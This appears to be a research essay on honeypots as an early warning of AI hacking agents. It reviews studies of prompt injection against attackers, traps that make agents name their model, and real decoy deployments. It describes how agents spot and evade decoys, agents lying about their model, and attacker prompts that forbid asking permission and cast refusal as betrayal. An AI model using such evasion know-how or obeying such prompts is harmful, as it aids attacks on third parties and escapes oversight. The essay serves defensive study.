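Failing to find something is evidence that it's absent, unless the search would probably have missed it anyway. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of the population report that they haven't had one, burglaries are at least rare. If only 10% report and none of them has had one, it's much less clear that burglaries are rare.

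The same holds for agents. Ten sweeping operators whose agents obey half of the time would all escape detection once in 1,024 tries, so a count of zero would be good evidence that there were fewer than ten. But ten operators who each pick 300 random servers would all escape 99.9% of the time. Palisade would need about 5,400 decoys instead of ten to give each of them even a 10% chance of reaching one.

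*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions when a trial reports no side effects. The first is how thorough the methods for detecting them were, and the second is how many patients were studied and for how long. For a honeypot, the equivalents are its sensitivity and the number of attackers who reached it. Both were decent in Palisade's case for attackers who were trying SSH servers in bulk with agents like GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025, so its low count is fairly informative about that group. It provides no evidence about attackers who never came to the decoys.

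### Using the count as an early warning

Palisade Research describes the honeypot as an early warning of malicious AI agents. An early warning requires less information than an estimate of their total number, because the contact probability can be unknown as long as it stays constant. If one operator in 5,000 reaches a decoy both this year and next, and sensitivity also stays constant, a tenfold rise in operators will produce a tenfold rise in true detections.

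But both numbers are likely to change soon. Suppose the number of operators quadruples in a year, while better training cuts the share of agents that obey the message from 80% to 20%. The expected number of detections would stay the same, and someone watching the dashboard would conclude that neither had changed.

Updating the message could restore the sensitivity, but then a rise in detections might come from the better message. Palisade also planned to add websites, databases, email services and industrial control systems as decoys, which would reach more kinds of attackers but would make the new totals impossible to compare with the old ones. A fairer comparison would keep some decoys unchanged, run the old and new messages side by side for a while, and regularly test both messages on a set of current agents. The tests would show how much of a change in the count came from changes in how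 agents react to the messages.

Detections per month from a fixed set of decoys are a safer measure than detections per attempt, because total traffic can change sharply while the number of agents stays the same. An SSH honeypot described by SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 244,344 probes on 2 May 2026, and later that month its daily traffic fell by nearly 95%, which the write-up links to the ceasefire in the Iran war. If agents had been visiting that honeypot at a steady rate, their share of the traffic would have risen almost twentyfold with no new agents.

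Finally, the change has to be large enough to stand out from chance. If a honeypot caught seven independent agents one year and 14 the next, a split at least that uneven would happen about 19% of the time even if the use of agents hadn't changed. A rise from seven to 21 would be convincing, since chance would produce such a split only about 1% of the time. So at Palisade's numbers, the use of agents would have to roughly triple before the honeypot could give a reliable warning.

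A rise would still be more informative than a flat count. Developers are training models to resist injected text, so an unchanged message probably catches a smaller share of agents over time. If detections tripled anyway, the number of agents reaching the decoys would probably have grown even more, unless publicity had brought in more curious people and students. A flat count could mean that few people use agents, or that many do but their agents no longer follow the injected text.

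## Controlled tests of whether honeypots catch current agents

Researchers can test whether honeypots still catch current agents by running the attacking agents themselves. Because they know every visitor is an agent, they can count how many the honeypot misses and calculate its sensitivity. Palisade did this in 2024 with agents built on GPT-4o, and other groups have since tested much newer models. In some of these tests the decoy was the agent's only target, so the contact probability was 1. In others the agent also had a real target and could skip the decoys.

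### Injected text and newer models

Pasquini and colleagues compared two ways of getting an agent to name its language model: injecting text and making the name a condition of connecting. Their decoy was a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that appeared to hold access keys for a group of electricity substations. MCP is a standard that connects AI programs to outside tools. They built four versions. The first opened a session only if the visitor named its model in the connection request, as though the protocol required this. The second asked for nothing. The third contained an injected message telling the agent to send its model's name to a certain address on the server. The fourth used the same message but addressed the agent as Mixtral, a model that none of the agents ran on.

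Five models attacked each version three times, for a total of 60 runs. Agents revealed their true model name in 14 of the 15 runs where the request was built into the protocol, and in none of the 30 runs with injected messages.

The wording of the message came from AgentDojo, as did the wording of Palisade's. Palisade's GPT-4o agents obeyed their message every time, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Palisade began by asking for a harmless command and Pasquini and colleagues asked for the agent's identity. The newer agents did react, though, sending 27 posts to the address in the message. Some were empty, some contained a placeholder, and some gave the name Mixtral, which the agents had just read in the message. An attacker may have a reason to post to the address even after spotting the trick, since an unfamiliar address on a server could have a flaw worth testing.

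Those 27 posts matter for counting agents because the agents had read about the address in the injected text. Anything sent there suggests that the visitor understood the text, which an ordinary script can't do. The honeypot's owner would learn that an agent (or a curious person) had visited, but not which model it used. It's unclear how often this would work, because the posts could have come from as many as 27 of the 30 runs or from only a few runs in which agents posted repeatedly.

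Palisade's honeypot might have missed even the agents that posted, because it is triggered by one particular command and these agents sent something else. A trap triggered by any reaction to the text would catch more agents, and probably more curious people too.

Pasquini and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning during the attack and interviewed them afterwards. They excluded 20 of the 60 runs because a name left over from the lab had revealed the trap. In all 21 remaining runs with an injected message, the agent called it a prompt injection during the attack, and in 12 of them it went on to call the server a honeypot or a trap. In the version with the built-in request, no agent treated it as hostile during the attack, and only two of nine brought it up when the researchers asked.

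An agent that recognises a honeypot can spoil it for later visits. These agents carried on attacking, but they told their operators what they had found, and one report described the address as "an intentional trap on this target". An operator who reads that can drop the server from the target list, warn other people, and ignore whatever the agent brought back. The honeypot then loses the visits that would have followed. Its record of the first visit is also less useful, since an agent that suspects a trap may behave differently from one that thinks it has found a real server.

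The built-in request did much better because an agent can't reach the keys until it fills in the required field, while it gains nothing by answering an injected message. Hackers also expect servers to reject badly formed requests, so correcting one is routine. With only fifteen runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 68%, but that would still be far above the rate for injected text.

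### Traps that make agents identify themselves

Pasquini and colleagues call this kind of decoy a shibboleth trap, after the biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced a word. They tested such traps on 15 models, using agents with tasks such as stealing credentials or getting in quietly. Three of the traps prompted the agent for its model's name: the MCP server, an imitation of a desk that approves changes to a system, and an SSH server.

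Agents often gave a false name without any instruction to lie. Of the 16,925 names they sent, 7,854 belonged to another model or to none. Many agents gave the names of retired models, such as old versions of Claude and GPT-4o, perhaps because those names are common in training data. In one run, an agent built on Grok 4.6 sent 123 connection requests under 69 different names and gave its true name once.

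A simple way to identify an agent's model is to take the first name it gives that has the right format and isn't on a list of common fakes. This rule picked the right model in 89% of runs, while the first name an agent gave was right in 76%.

If the agent never gives a usable name, the researchers can try to identify its model from how it writes. The MCP trap requires several short texts, such as an entry for an operator's log, before it releases the keys. A program cuts these texts into fragments of two to five letters, gives less weight to common fragments, and compares the result with the average for each known model. On its own, this method picked the right model out of 15 in 45% of runs on the MCP trap and 54% on the change desk, compared with 7% expected from random guessing.

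Together, the two methods named the right model in 91% and 92% of runs. The figures hardly changed when the researchers tested the program on a harness or a type of task that was new to it. A fourth trap correctly identified the harness in 92% of runs from how it handled passwords and slow commands.

Counting agents doesn't require the correct model name. Agents sent some model name in 99% of runs on the MCP trap, 95% on the change desk and 87% on the SSH server. Even a wrong name, such as a retired version of Claude, reveals an agent, because a password-guessing script wouldn't normally send one. The sensitivity is therefore around nine in ten for an agent that reaches one of these traps and tries to get what is inside.

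That figure probably somewhat overstates how well the traps work. The researchers had an AI system design the traps, test them on attacking agents, ask those agents what had made them suspicious, and revise the traps. These tests used models from the same group of 15. All the visitors were also agents, so the researchers did not measure how often people or scripts would be mistaken for agents.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested what happens when an operator tells an agent to lie. They told agents built on six models to hide their identity and give one of three false names. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in the other 8%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 8% for the rule that reads names, but only from 81% to 77% for the program that reads writing. Trusting a name only if the database already held samples of that model's writing brought the accuracy of the two methods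 combined back to 79%.

Although the lie hides which model is running, every one of these agents still filled in the field, so a honeypot would have counted them all. To avoid being counted, an agent would have to leave without the keys or get past the request in a way that looks human.

Other methods identify the model without asking for anything. Ediga and Chattopadhyay's *Trace* (2026) uses the shell commands an agent types on a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it names the correct model family in 98% of sessions. But the test had one model from each of seven families, all on the same hacking exercise, and the program had to choose one of the seven. Such a program would presumably name a model family even if a person logged in.

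*Known By Their Actions* (2026) does something similar for web-browsing agents, using their actions and timing, and assumes the website's owner already knows that the visitor is an agent. Both methods could help investigators learn more about an agent they have caught, but counting agents requires first telling them apart from everyone else.

### Response speed in models that reason

Palisade's honeypot relies partly on timing for that earlier step, with a limit of about 1.7 seconds that came from tests on GPT-4o agents. The limit suits a model that writes a command almost immediately, but many newer models write out their reasoning first. A model that produces 100 words a second needs a tenth of a second to write a ten-word command. If it first writes 500 words of reasoning, the command comes five seconds later.

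Pasquini and colleagues published a trace of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, attacking an early version of the MCP trap. While it was writing the required texts, its requests came about three to nine seconds apart. Part of each gap was spent writing the text, so a reasoning model might send short commands faster. But another agent, built on Mistral Medium 3.5, took two seconds just to correct a rejected connection request, which is already over the limit.

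An agent that takes three to nine seconds to respond is about as fast as a person. The slow visitor to Palisade's honeypot had a median response time of 4.3 seconds. Reworr and Volkov took it for a person, which was reasonable because few hacking agents in 2024 ran on models that reasoned at length. If the same session appeared today, its timing would not help distinguish an agent from a person.

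Raising the limit wouldn't solve the problem. A ten-second limit would include Kimi K3, but also nearly everyone who uses a command line, since they can type a familiar command in that time.

Defenders also can't distinguish agents from scripts by speed. Scripts are usually faster, but a script that waits for a slow server can take a second or two, and agents can send requests as fast as scripts. In the Grok run, the agent gave its true name and then four false ones within 0.4 seconds, most likely because it had written a small script to send them. Earlier in the same run, about two and a half minutes had passed between its sessions. LimaCharlie, a security company, describes agents as faster than people and slower than scripts, with irregular pauses. That may be true on average, but a single agent's speed can resemble a person's at one moment and a script's at the next.

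A better test would measure how much a visitor writes in the time available. In one gap of 8.9 seconds, Kimi K3 wrote 62 words of plausible prose about checks on a substation, which is more than 400 words a minute and several times the speed of a good typist. A script could send a stored paragraph even faster, but that paragraph wouldn't fit a request the script's author hadn't anticipated. A person could paste in text from a chatbot, but getting it would probably take longer than nine seconds.

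### Agents that recognise decoys

A trap fails if the agent leaves before reaching it. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested how well agents recognise honeypots, using three open-weight models and eleven arrangements of real and fake services. They ran two versions of their agent, also called Rouxii, that differed only in the prompt. Both got raw scan results, and one also got guidance on interpreting known signs of a honeypot. The agent identified 19% of the decoys without the guidance and 97% with it. The guided version mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time.

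The signs appeared at nearly the same rate in both versions. The guidance changed how the models interpreted them, so an operator could get most of the benefit by adding text to a prompt, without new tools or a better model.

The 19% figure is misleading for SSH honeypots because most of the decoys imitated industrial equipment, which the models without guidance almost never recognised. They recognised Cowrie, the program that Palisade's honeypot is based on, much more often. The table compares Rouxii with PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, two existing hacking agents that had no guidance about decoys.

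| Agent | Guidance on decoys | Cowrie decoys identified | All decoys identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouxii | Yes | 141 of 144 (98%) | 97% |
| Rouxii | No | 98 of 144 (68%) | 19% |
| HackingBuddy | No | 31 of 198 (16%) | 16% (it attacks only SSH) |
| PentestGPT | No | 8 of 144 (6%) | 11% |

Rouxii identified 68% of the Cowrie decoys without guidance, and all 48 when it used Gemma 4 as its model. The same models did far worse in the other two harnesses. PentestGPT's figure is low partly because it often got stuck, and it genuinely engaged with only 38% of the decoys of all types. Rouxii also had to classify each service, with "honeypot" as one of the options. Nobody prompts the model to do this in a real attack, so a model that can identify a honeypot when asked may not do so unprompted. Palisade had also changed its copy of Cowrie to make it harder to recognise. I would guess that a typical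 agent in 2026 recognises such a decoy less than 68% of the time, but nobody has measured this.

An agent has to contact a honeypot before it can recognise it as a decoy, so the honeypot still records something. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) show why that record might be useless for counting agents. They studied an attacker with a limited budget for running a model, who wants to break into as many real machines as possible while wasting little of that budget on decoys. Their test network had 8 honeypots and 12 vulnerable real machines.

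Xie and colleagues' agent first has an ordinary program check each machine from outside and drop those that look like decoys. It ranks the rest by how genuine they seem, how serious their flaws are, and how much of its budget it has already used on them. Once inside a machine, it runs a second check and leaves if the result suggests a decoy. They conclude that this lets an agent use its budget effectively in a network that mixes real machines with decoys. The second check was easier in their lab than it would be elsewhere, because they configured the decoys and the real machines to differ in exactly the respect that it tests.

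The first check has the most effect on a count of agents. A fixed program runs it, so a honeypot that fails the check only has contact with a script. Its log would show a short automated probe like millions of others. The injected message would never reach the model, or would reach it only as part of a summary, so the honeypot's owner would correctly record a script without knowing that an agent had sent it.

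Agents can also interfere with a decoy they have recognised. Cordeiro and colleagues disabled one type of industrial honeypot without leaving an entry in its log, and planted false data in another. They reported the flaws to the developers, but owners are often slow to install updates. An internet-wide study they cite found 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had gone without an update for at least 31 months.

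### Agents that take the bait anyway

Other tests make agents look easy to fool. The security firm Horizon3 summarised one in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), based on a study by its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They gave 21 models 174 snapshots of the kind of information a hacker collects, such as lists of files and web server responses. Some lines were harmless, some pointed to real weaknesses, and some were bait. The models chose to attack the bait 78.5% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 61% to 92%. In an earlier study, the rate for 47 human testers was 37%.

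Suspecting a trap made little difference to whether a model attacked. When a model wrote that something looked like a trap, it still attacked that target 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10%, but they attacked at similar rates, 73% and 68%.

Horizon3's models never attacked anything, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the tests in which agents recognised honeypots and could avoid them. The models marked lines in a text, so a bad choice had no consequences, and they could mark both the bait and a real weakness. They found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for the people, so they may have marked almost everything that looked attackable, whether it was real or not. A live agent might be much more selective if its operator had told it that a single alarm would end the operation.

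Horizon3 sells defences of this kind, so it has an interest in a high figure. In a Horizon3-sponsored interview with Alex Kantrowitz, its chief executive, Snehal Antani, said that AI clicks on decoys 92% of the time. That is the study's highest rate for any single model; the average is 78.5%. At a briefing covered in The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Antani was more careful and accepted that a capable attacker may still recognise the deception.

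Live tests suggest that where the bait is placed matters a great deal. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model a server with a real leaked key and several decoys nearby. In both sessions with decoys, the agent found the real key, copied the protected records in six requests, and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put a fake key in its place. Another small model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, it read the bait but tried a different key, then ran out of turns.

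An agent with a working route to its goal has no reason to explore, so it can avoid a decoy without recognising it as one. In *AgentTrap*, a 2026 test, placing decoys beside a vulnerable part of a website reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%, according to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026).

Decoys placed along an attack path do better. Tracebit, which makes decoy tools, ran 152 attacks with five leading models in a practice cloud network. SecurityBrief UK reports that no run completed an attack path without setting off at least one decoy. Some agents may have failed before they reached a decoy, so the result doesn't show that every agent set one off.

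Palisade's injected message appeared as soon as a visitor connected to the honeypot. However, someone attacking a particular company would not have needed to go through the honeypot.

A more convincing decoy also helps. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate 16 web applications and sent hacking agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, to attack them. The agents could report a honeypot and leave, but in most set-ups they did this well under 40% of the time. They also sent an average of about 79 requests per visit, compared with 31 for decoys that answered by fixed rules. A longer visit gives the owner more commands and text to examine, so a more convincing decoy could raise the sensitivity even without injected text.

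Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, went further and tried to stop the agents. They developed 15 techniques that exploit weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory. Most of the techniques don't need prompt injection. Some hide valuable files behind misleading text, some trap the agent in a loop, and some plant fake credentials that expose it. The defences protected all 11 practice machines tested. A stopped agent may still be hard to identify, since one caught in a loop may look much like a broken script. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the agents in this test had no explicit means of recognising deception, so the perfect score applies to attackers that weren't expecting deception.

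### Default agents and careful operators

These tests disagree mostly because of differences in what the operator has done. A default agent is a popular harness that someone has downloaded, connected to a model and given a target. It tends to fill in whatever a server requires and to use any key it finds. If it reaches a well-designed trap, it will probably be counted. A trap like Palisade's may miss it, because the agent may recognise the message and refuse to obey it, or obey but respond too slowly to be confirmed.

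Honeypots can also overcount. One that counts names would have recorded the Grok agent as dozens of different models. Inside a company, some of the agents that take the bait may be harmless. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it found on the server instead, and the system cut it off. Harmless agents are less of a problem for a decoy on the open internet, because the decoy has no legitimate users, but a researcher's agent could still be counted with the criminals'.

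When an operator is careful, nearly all the errors make the count too low. The operator can give the agent guidance on decoys, screen targets with an ordinary program first, and tell the agent to leave at the first sign of a trap. An agent that leaves early looks like a scanner. The operator can also tell the agent to lie about its model, but that wouldn't help, because the lie is itself a sign of an agent.

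The number of operators who take such care is unknown. The guidance takes little effort to provide, and much of the research on recognising honeypots is public. But the attacker whom Unit 42 identified had left session logs and settings exposed on the internet, which suggests that some people who run agents aren't careful.

Suppose 100 operators each send one agent to a modern trap, which catches 90% of the 80 default agents but only 5% of the 20 careful ones. On average, it would record 73 agents, 72 from default operators and one from a careful operator. The total would be too low by about a quarter, a tolerable error. But anyone who studied those 73 agents to learn how AI hackers work would learn almost nothing about the careful operators, who may well be more dangerous.

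Palisade's count is harder to correct because the agents changed while the honeypot was running. In late 2024, many agents probably resembled the GPT-4o agents that Palisade had tested. By the end of 2025, more of them would have run on models that reasoned at length and were trained to resist injected text, so the honeypot probably caught a smaller share of them. If only 5% of agents obeyed the message, instead of half, the count would be consistent with up to 288 operators sweeping every SSH server, instead of up to 29.

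## Which attackers reach a honeypot, and what other decoys caught

A honeypot can only catch agents that reach it. Palisade's decoys imitated SSH servers, so the chance that an agent reached them depended on how many agent operators are interested in SSH servers. Price is one reason to think few are.

### What an agent costs per target

Guessing weak SSH passwords is already almost free. Suppose a script on a rented machine that costs $5 a month tries a few common passwords on 100 servers a minute. It would try them on about 4.3 million servers a month, at a ten-thousandth of a cent each. Trying all 15.4 million SSH servers on the internet would cost about $18.

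An agent costs far more because of the model's fees. Most providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and agents use many tokens because the harness resends the full instructions to the model at every step. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a real prompt for a hacking agent called Strix that was 140,000 characters long, or roughly 35,000 tokens. If the agent takes 20 steps on a server, the model processes about 700,000 tokens. Prices vary a lot between models, but at an assumed dollar per million tokens this comes to 70 cents per server. Providers often charge less for text the model has just processed, and many agents have shorter instructions, so a thrifty operator might pay 10 cents. Sending the agent to every SSH server would then cost between $1.5 million and $10.8 million.

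To justify that cost, the agent would have to take over servers that the script can't. If a hijacked server is worth $2 to a criminal, an agent that costs 10 cents per target has to take over one extra server for every 20 it tries to break even. At 70 cents, it needs about one in three. The agent gains nothing extra from a server with a weak password, since the script gets in too. Palisade's decoys were easy to break into, so they were the kind of target where an agent has the least advantage.

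Attackers who go after valuable targets can more easily afford an AI agent. Suppose one in 100 of an extortion gang's attacks succeeds, and each successful attack brings in $50,000. An attack is then worth $500 on average, so a model bill of $20 per company hardly matters, especially if the agent replaces days of skilled work. The gang will pick companies that can pay, and a spy will pick organisations that hold particular secrets. Neither has much reason to log in to an unknown server just because its password is easy to guess.

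These prices and rewards are made up, and the argument doesn't fit some operators. A criminal could break in with a script and send an agent only to the servers that look promising. A student testing a homemade agent isn't trying to make a profit, and 10 cents is cheap for an experiment. Other operators run their agents on somebody else's model and don't pay for the tokens, so an agent that gains them one extra server in a thousand may still be worth running.

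### How a decoy's address changes its visitors

Attackers don't target internet addresses evenly, so two identical decoys can get different visitors. Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Cloud Watching*, compared a week of traffic from July 2021 at honeypots in 23 countries, on the networks of five cloud companies and two educational institutions. In 44% of the groups of neighbouring SSH honeypots, the networks that sent the most traffic differed significantly between honeypots. In Singapore, one of four identical honeypots got visits from about a thousand times as many addresses belonging to one internet provider as the others did. Thousands of machines in the Tsunami botnet, a network of hijacked computers, went to a single address in a block of 256.

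Differences like these matter when only seven addresses have triggered a trap. Palisade had ten decoys in ten countries, and another ten addresses in the same countries might have produced a noticeably different count. It would also be hard to learn much by comparing Palisade's decoys with each other, because with one decoy per country, a difference could come from the country or just from the address. Izhikevich and colleagues warn against such direct comparisons for this reason.

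They also tested whether attackers use the search engines where Palisade had its decoys listed. They set up honeypots on addresses that had hosted nothing for at least four years, and let Shodan or Censys find some of them. SSH honeypots that Shodan had found received 2.8 times as much malicious traffic per hour as hidden ones. However, three networks scanned the web honeypots that weren't on Censys and avoided every one that was. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind for SSH, so being listed probably attracted more visitors to Palisade's decoys than it drove away.

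A listing still wouldn't have brought many agents from operators who pick only a few servers. In the earlier example, 100 operators who each chose 300 random SSH servers would have produced an expected 0.01 detections. If a listing made each decoy 2.8 times as likely to be chosen, that would rise to about 0.03. Decoys would have to be chosen around 100 times as often as ordinary servers before one detection became likely.

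Some attackers also avoid addresses where they expect to find nothing useful. Researchers have traditionally recorded the traffic that reaches large blocks of unused addresses, called network telescopes. In *DSCOPE*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel compared one of these with a telescope made of short-lived machines rented from Amazon. The rented machines received up to 450 times as much traffic aimed specifically at the cloud as random scanning would have produced. Some scanners arrived only after an address had answered somebody, apparently using information from an earlier scan, and these scanners avoided the traditional telescope 90% of the time. Attackers could presumably avoid known honeypots in the same way, and a decoy that keeps its address for a year leaves plenty of time for someone to list it.

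Keeping a decoy at the same address for a long time also adds fewer new visitors than one might expect. Pauley and colleagues estimate that a new address receives 90% of its normal traffic within 72 minutes. Moving decoys to new addresses would therefore usually reach more kinds of attackers than leaving them in place. This may not hold for agents that look for targets on Shodan, since the search engine takes time to list a new server.

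More recent data can be used to estimate how many visitors a set of decoys misses. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models locally. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two were on a university network. In 84 days, 2,793 addresses contacted the decoys. About 65% contacted only one decoy, and 8% contacted all four.

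If every address had the same chance of reaching each decoy, and 65% of the addresses seen reached just one, then only 0.4% would have reached all four. The actual figure was 8%, so the visitors were probably a mixture of a few that scan the whole internet and many that are more selective. If the 8% were the ones scanning the whole internet, the rest had about a 19% chance of reaching any particular decoy and a 57% chance of reaching at least one. Roughly 2,000 more of these selective addresses would then have missed all four.

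The number that missed them could be much higher, because very selective attackers hardly appear in the data. On the other hand, an attacker who divides a list of targets among many addresses can reach every decoy even though each address reaches only one. Elzer and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for the low overlap.

These chances are much higher than the one in 5,100 from the SSH example, mainly because exposed Ollama servers are scarce. Elzer and colleagues cite nearly 20,000 on Shodan. An operator who picked 300 of these at random would have about a 14% chance of reaching one of ten decoys, roughly 700 times the chance for SSH. A few decoys can therefore catch a good share of the people looking for a rare kind of server.

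### Attacks on AI systems and attacks by AI agents

Exposed AI servers attract a lot of hostile traffic, which people can easily mistake for evidence of AI hackers. The attacker may be a person with an ordinary script, and an AI agent can attack any target, not just AI systems. Elzer and colleagues distinguish attacks that use AI from attacks against it, and they study the second kind.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported 91,403 attack sessions on its imitation Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. The sessions included two campaigns. In one, visitors tried to make the servers connect to outside addresses, a common test for a certain flaw. GreyNoise thinks these visitors were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters. The same technical fingerprint appeared in 99% of these attacks, which suggests a shared automated tool.

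The other campaign accounted for 80,469 sessions, or 88% of the total, all from two addresses. Over eleven days, they tested servers for more than 73 models, looking for misconfigured ones that would give free access to commercial AI services. They sent the word "hi" 32,716 times and asked how many states there are in the United States 27,778 times. GreyNoise attributes this to a professional attacker building a list of targets. A simple script can send fixed questions and save the answers, and GreyNoise's account contains no evidence that an agent was choosing them.

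In about 79% of the 290,887 interactions that Elzer and colleagues recorded between June and September 2026, the visitor only asked what software or models a server had. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, more than a fifth of the total. Simple sums were the largest group of requests that used the supposed model. Some visitors attacked the servers, for example by trying to install cryptocurrency miners or to create a model instructed to ask users for Bitcoin donations.

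One visitor from a Russian internet provider tried a series of attacks and named its requests after known vulnerabilities, but some of the vulnerability numbers were unrelated or didn't exist. A language model that invents references could produce such a list, and so could a careless person. Even if a model wrote the script, a person may have run it, which would make this an AI-assisted attack rather than the work of an AI agent.

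A few requests included tools for reading and writing files or looking up the weather, which suggests that somebody wanted to use the model in an agent. But Elzer and colleagues found no visitor who used their decoys to attack someone else. By the rule of three, fewer than about one in 930 of the addresses that reached the decoys would have tried such an attack, if the decoys could have recorded it.

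They may well have been unable to, because they had no language model behind them. The simpler version gave fixed replies, while the better one could repeat a phrase, do a sum or look up an answer to a common question. Visitors also asked the decoys to reverse 1,531 different strings of letters, a test that a program can easily check and a list of stored answers can't cover. An operator who gets a wrong answer to such a test has no reason to send anything else. The attacks through other people's models may have gone only to servers that passed.

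### Decoys that received an agent's instructions

When an operator does use an exposed model server to run an agent, the server's owner can read the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the results of its earlier steps. The harness sends all of these to the server because it takes the place of the model. Normally, only the AI developer or the operator could read them. The owner can therefore tell that the visitor is an agent without using a prompt injection or a speed test.

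Zenity Labs, a security research group, built a network of such decoys, which imitated model servers, agents, and gateways that pass requests on to paid AI services. According to its *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*, the group spread them over several cloud providers and regions, partly to tell broad scanning from targeted attacks. Between March and May 2026, the group caught three operators who tried to use the decoys as the model for an agent.

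The clearest case was the Strix prompt, which told the agent never to ask for permission and to take at least 2,000 steps. The operator pointed it at a French auction website and repeatedly told it to try again, so a person was probably following the attack. Zenity Labs blocked the attempt before the agent could do anything. The Strix instructions claimed full authorisation to test the target, but this is doubtful because they also told the agent to hide its name from the website, and a tester with permission would have little need to use a stranger's model.

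Only the first of the three operators had a victim in mind. The second sent the descriptions of 150 hacking tools from HexStrike AI, a free package that lets an agent run them, but gave the agent no target. The third connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with instructions to analyse websites and never mention ethics. Zenity Labs thinks this person was reverse-engineering web pages. The connection also revealed an account name and a harmless programming project, so this person may not have been a hacker in the usual sense.

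The three requests for which Zenity Labs gives dates all arrived on 19 or 20 March. The operators appear to have been separate people, so perhaps the decoys had just turned up in a search engine or on a shared list of free models. Such a listing could bring several operators at once, in which case a burst of catches wouldn't mean that agents had become more common.

Symantec's researchers caught the most ambitious agent in the summer of 2026, with a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the agent's instructions gave it about 74 tools for finding targets across the internet, breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling hijacked machines. In what the operators called "Skynet" mode, the agent was to take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval and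 install cryptocurrency miners along the way.

The instructions were also meant to stop the model from refusing. One part described reading passwords and keys in configuration files as ordinary programming work. Another gave the model the role of a companion devoted to the operator and described any refusal as betrayal. The operators evidently expected some of the models they hijacked to be commercial ones with safety training.

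The next day, a different address sent a request for help decoding a command that turned out to install a miner on camera servers. If the same operators sent it, counting attackers by address would count them twice.

This is the strongest evidence from any decoy that someone was preparing autonomous attacks, since the instructions left no decisions to a person. The instructions don't show whether the agent ever succeeded, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that the honeypot didn't execute the attacker's tools. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* presents the operators' plan as fact when it reports that the agent deployed miners and stole credentials. It also notes that Symantec didn't say how many attackers or victims there were.

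Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. News coverage of the agent included the 127,000 figure, which is the number of requests, not of agents. According to Help Net Security, most of the requests were searches for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys, and probes for exposed configuration files. The agent's instructions arrived among these requests, which were mostly attacks on AI systems.

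This kind of bait attracts harmless agents too. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a repost of an August 2026 notice from SANS Internet Storm Center, describes a decoy model server that someone had added to a service offering "free" models. The decoy then received a genuine coding agent's session, including the user's earlier conversation and the contents of folders. The user may not have known where the free model came from. The owner of such a decoy therefore has to read what each agent was trying to do before counting it as an attacker.

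### Traps that name the attacker's software

NebuSec, a security company, tried more aggressive decoys, called ArtexPot, which contain files that run hidden code when a visitor opens them with common tools. If an agent downloads and opens one of these files, the code runs on the attacker's machine and connects back to NebuSec.

The Japanese technology site @IT reports that NebuSec tested six of these decoys on ARTEX, a ready-made system that plans and carries out attacks on any web address the operator enters. In 33 of 36 laboratory runs, NebuSec gained full control of the isolated environment ARTEX ran in. One of these took 27 seconds. In some runs, one part of ARTEX recorded a warning that a file was dangerous, but another part opened it anyway. Direct prompt injection failed in all eight attempts, much as it had in the laboratory tests by Pasquini and colleagues.

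NebuSec put the decoys on its public website on 15 November 2026. On 30 November it recorded visits from attack agents, including five verified sessions in which a visitor's machine connected back. Two came from ARTEX and three from a framework that NebuSec couldn't name. NebuSec got only ordinary user rights on the visitors' machines and couldn't confirm which action had set off the code.

Sessions like these are better evidence than a fast reply to an odd message, because NebuSec could examine the connecting machine. But the company had published its report about ArtexPot on 28 November, two days before the visits. Some of the visitors may have been readers who had a copy of ARTEX and wanted to see the trap work. The five sessions could also have come from two people, one using each tool.

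Other researchers may be reluctant to copy the method. Pasquini and colleagues regard running code on an attacker's machine as a form of hacking back, so they don't consider it generally applicable.

Pasquini and colleagues have also run a small deployment of their own traps on the internet, which recorded real attack attempts. In one attempt, a trap identified the model as DeepSeek-V4.1 and the harness as DeepSeek Harness. Neither was in their laboratory tests, so the agent presumably gave both names itself. DeepSeek-V4.1 is too recent to be one of the usual false names. They call the findings so far sparse and plan a much larger network. They don't report how many visitors the traps had, so we can't yet tell from the deployment how common agents are.

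### More agents or better bait

The deployments look like this side by side:

| Decoys | What they imitated | Period | Recorded traffic | AI agents identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | SSH servers | 2024 to December 2025 | 16.6 million attempts | 14 potential, 3 of them confirmed |
| GreyNoise | Ollama servers | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | None reported |
| Zenity Labs | Model servers and gateways | March to May 2026 | – | 3 operators' agents, one with a live target |
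| Elzer and colleagues | Ollama servers | June to September 2026 | 290,887 interactions | None attacking others |
| Symantec, as reported by Help Net Security | An unprotected AI service | Summer to October 2026 | Over 127,000 requests | 1 agent's full instructions |
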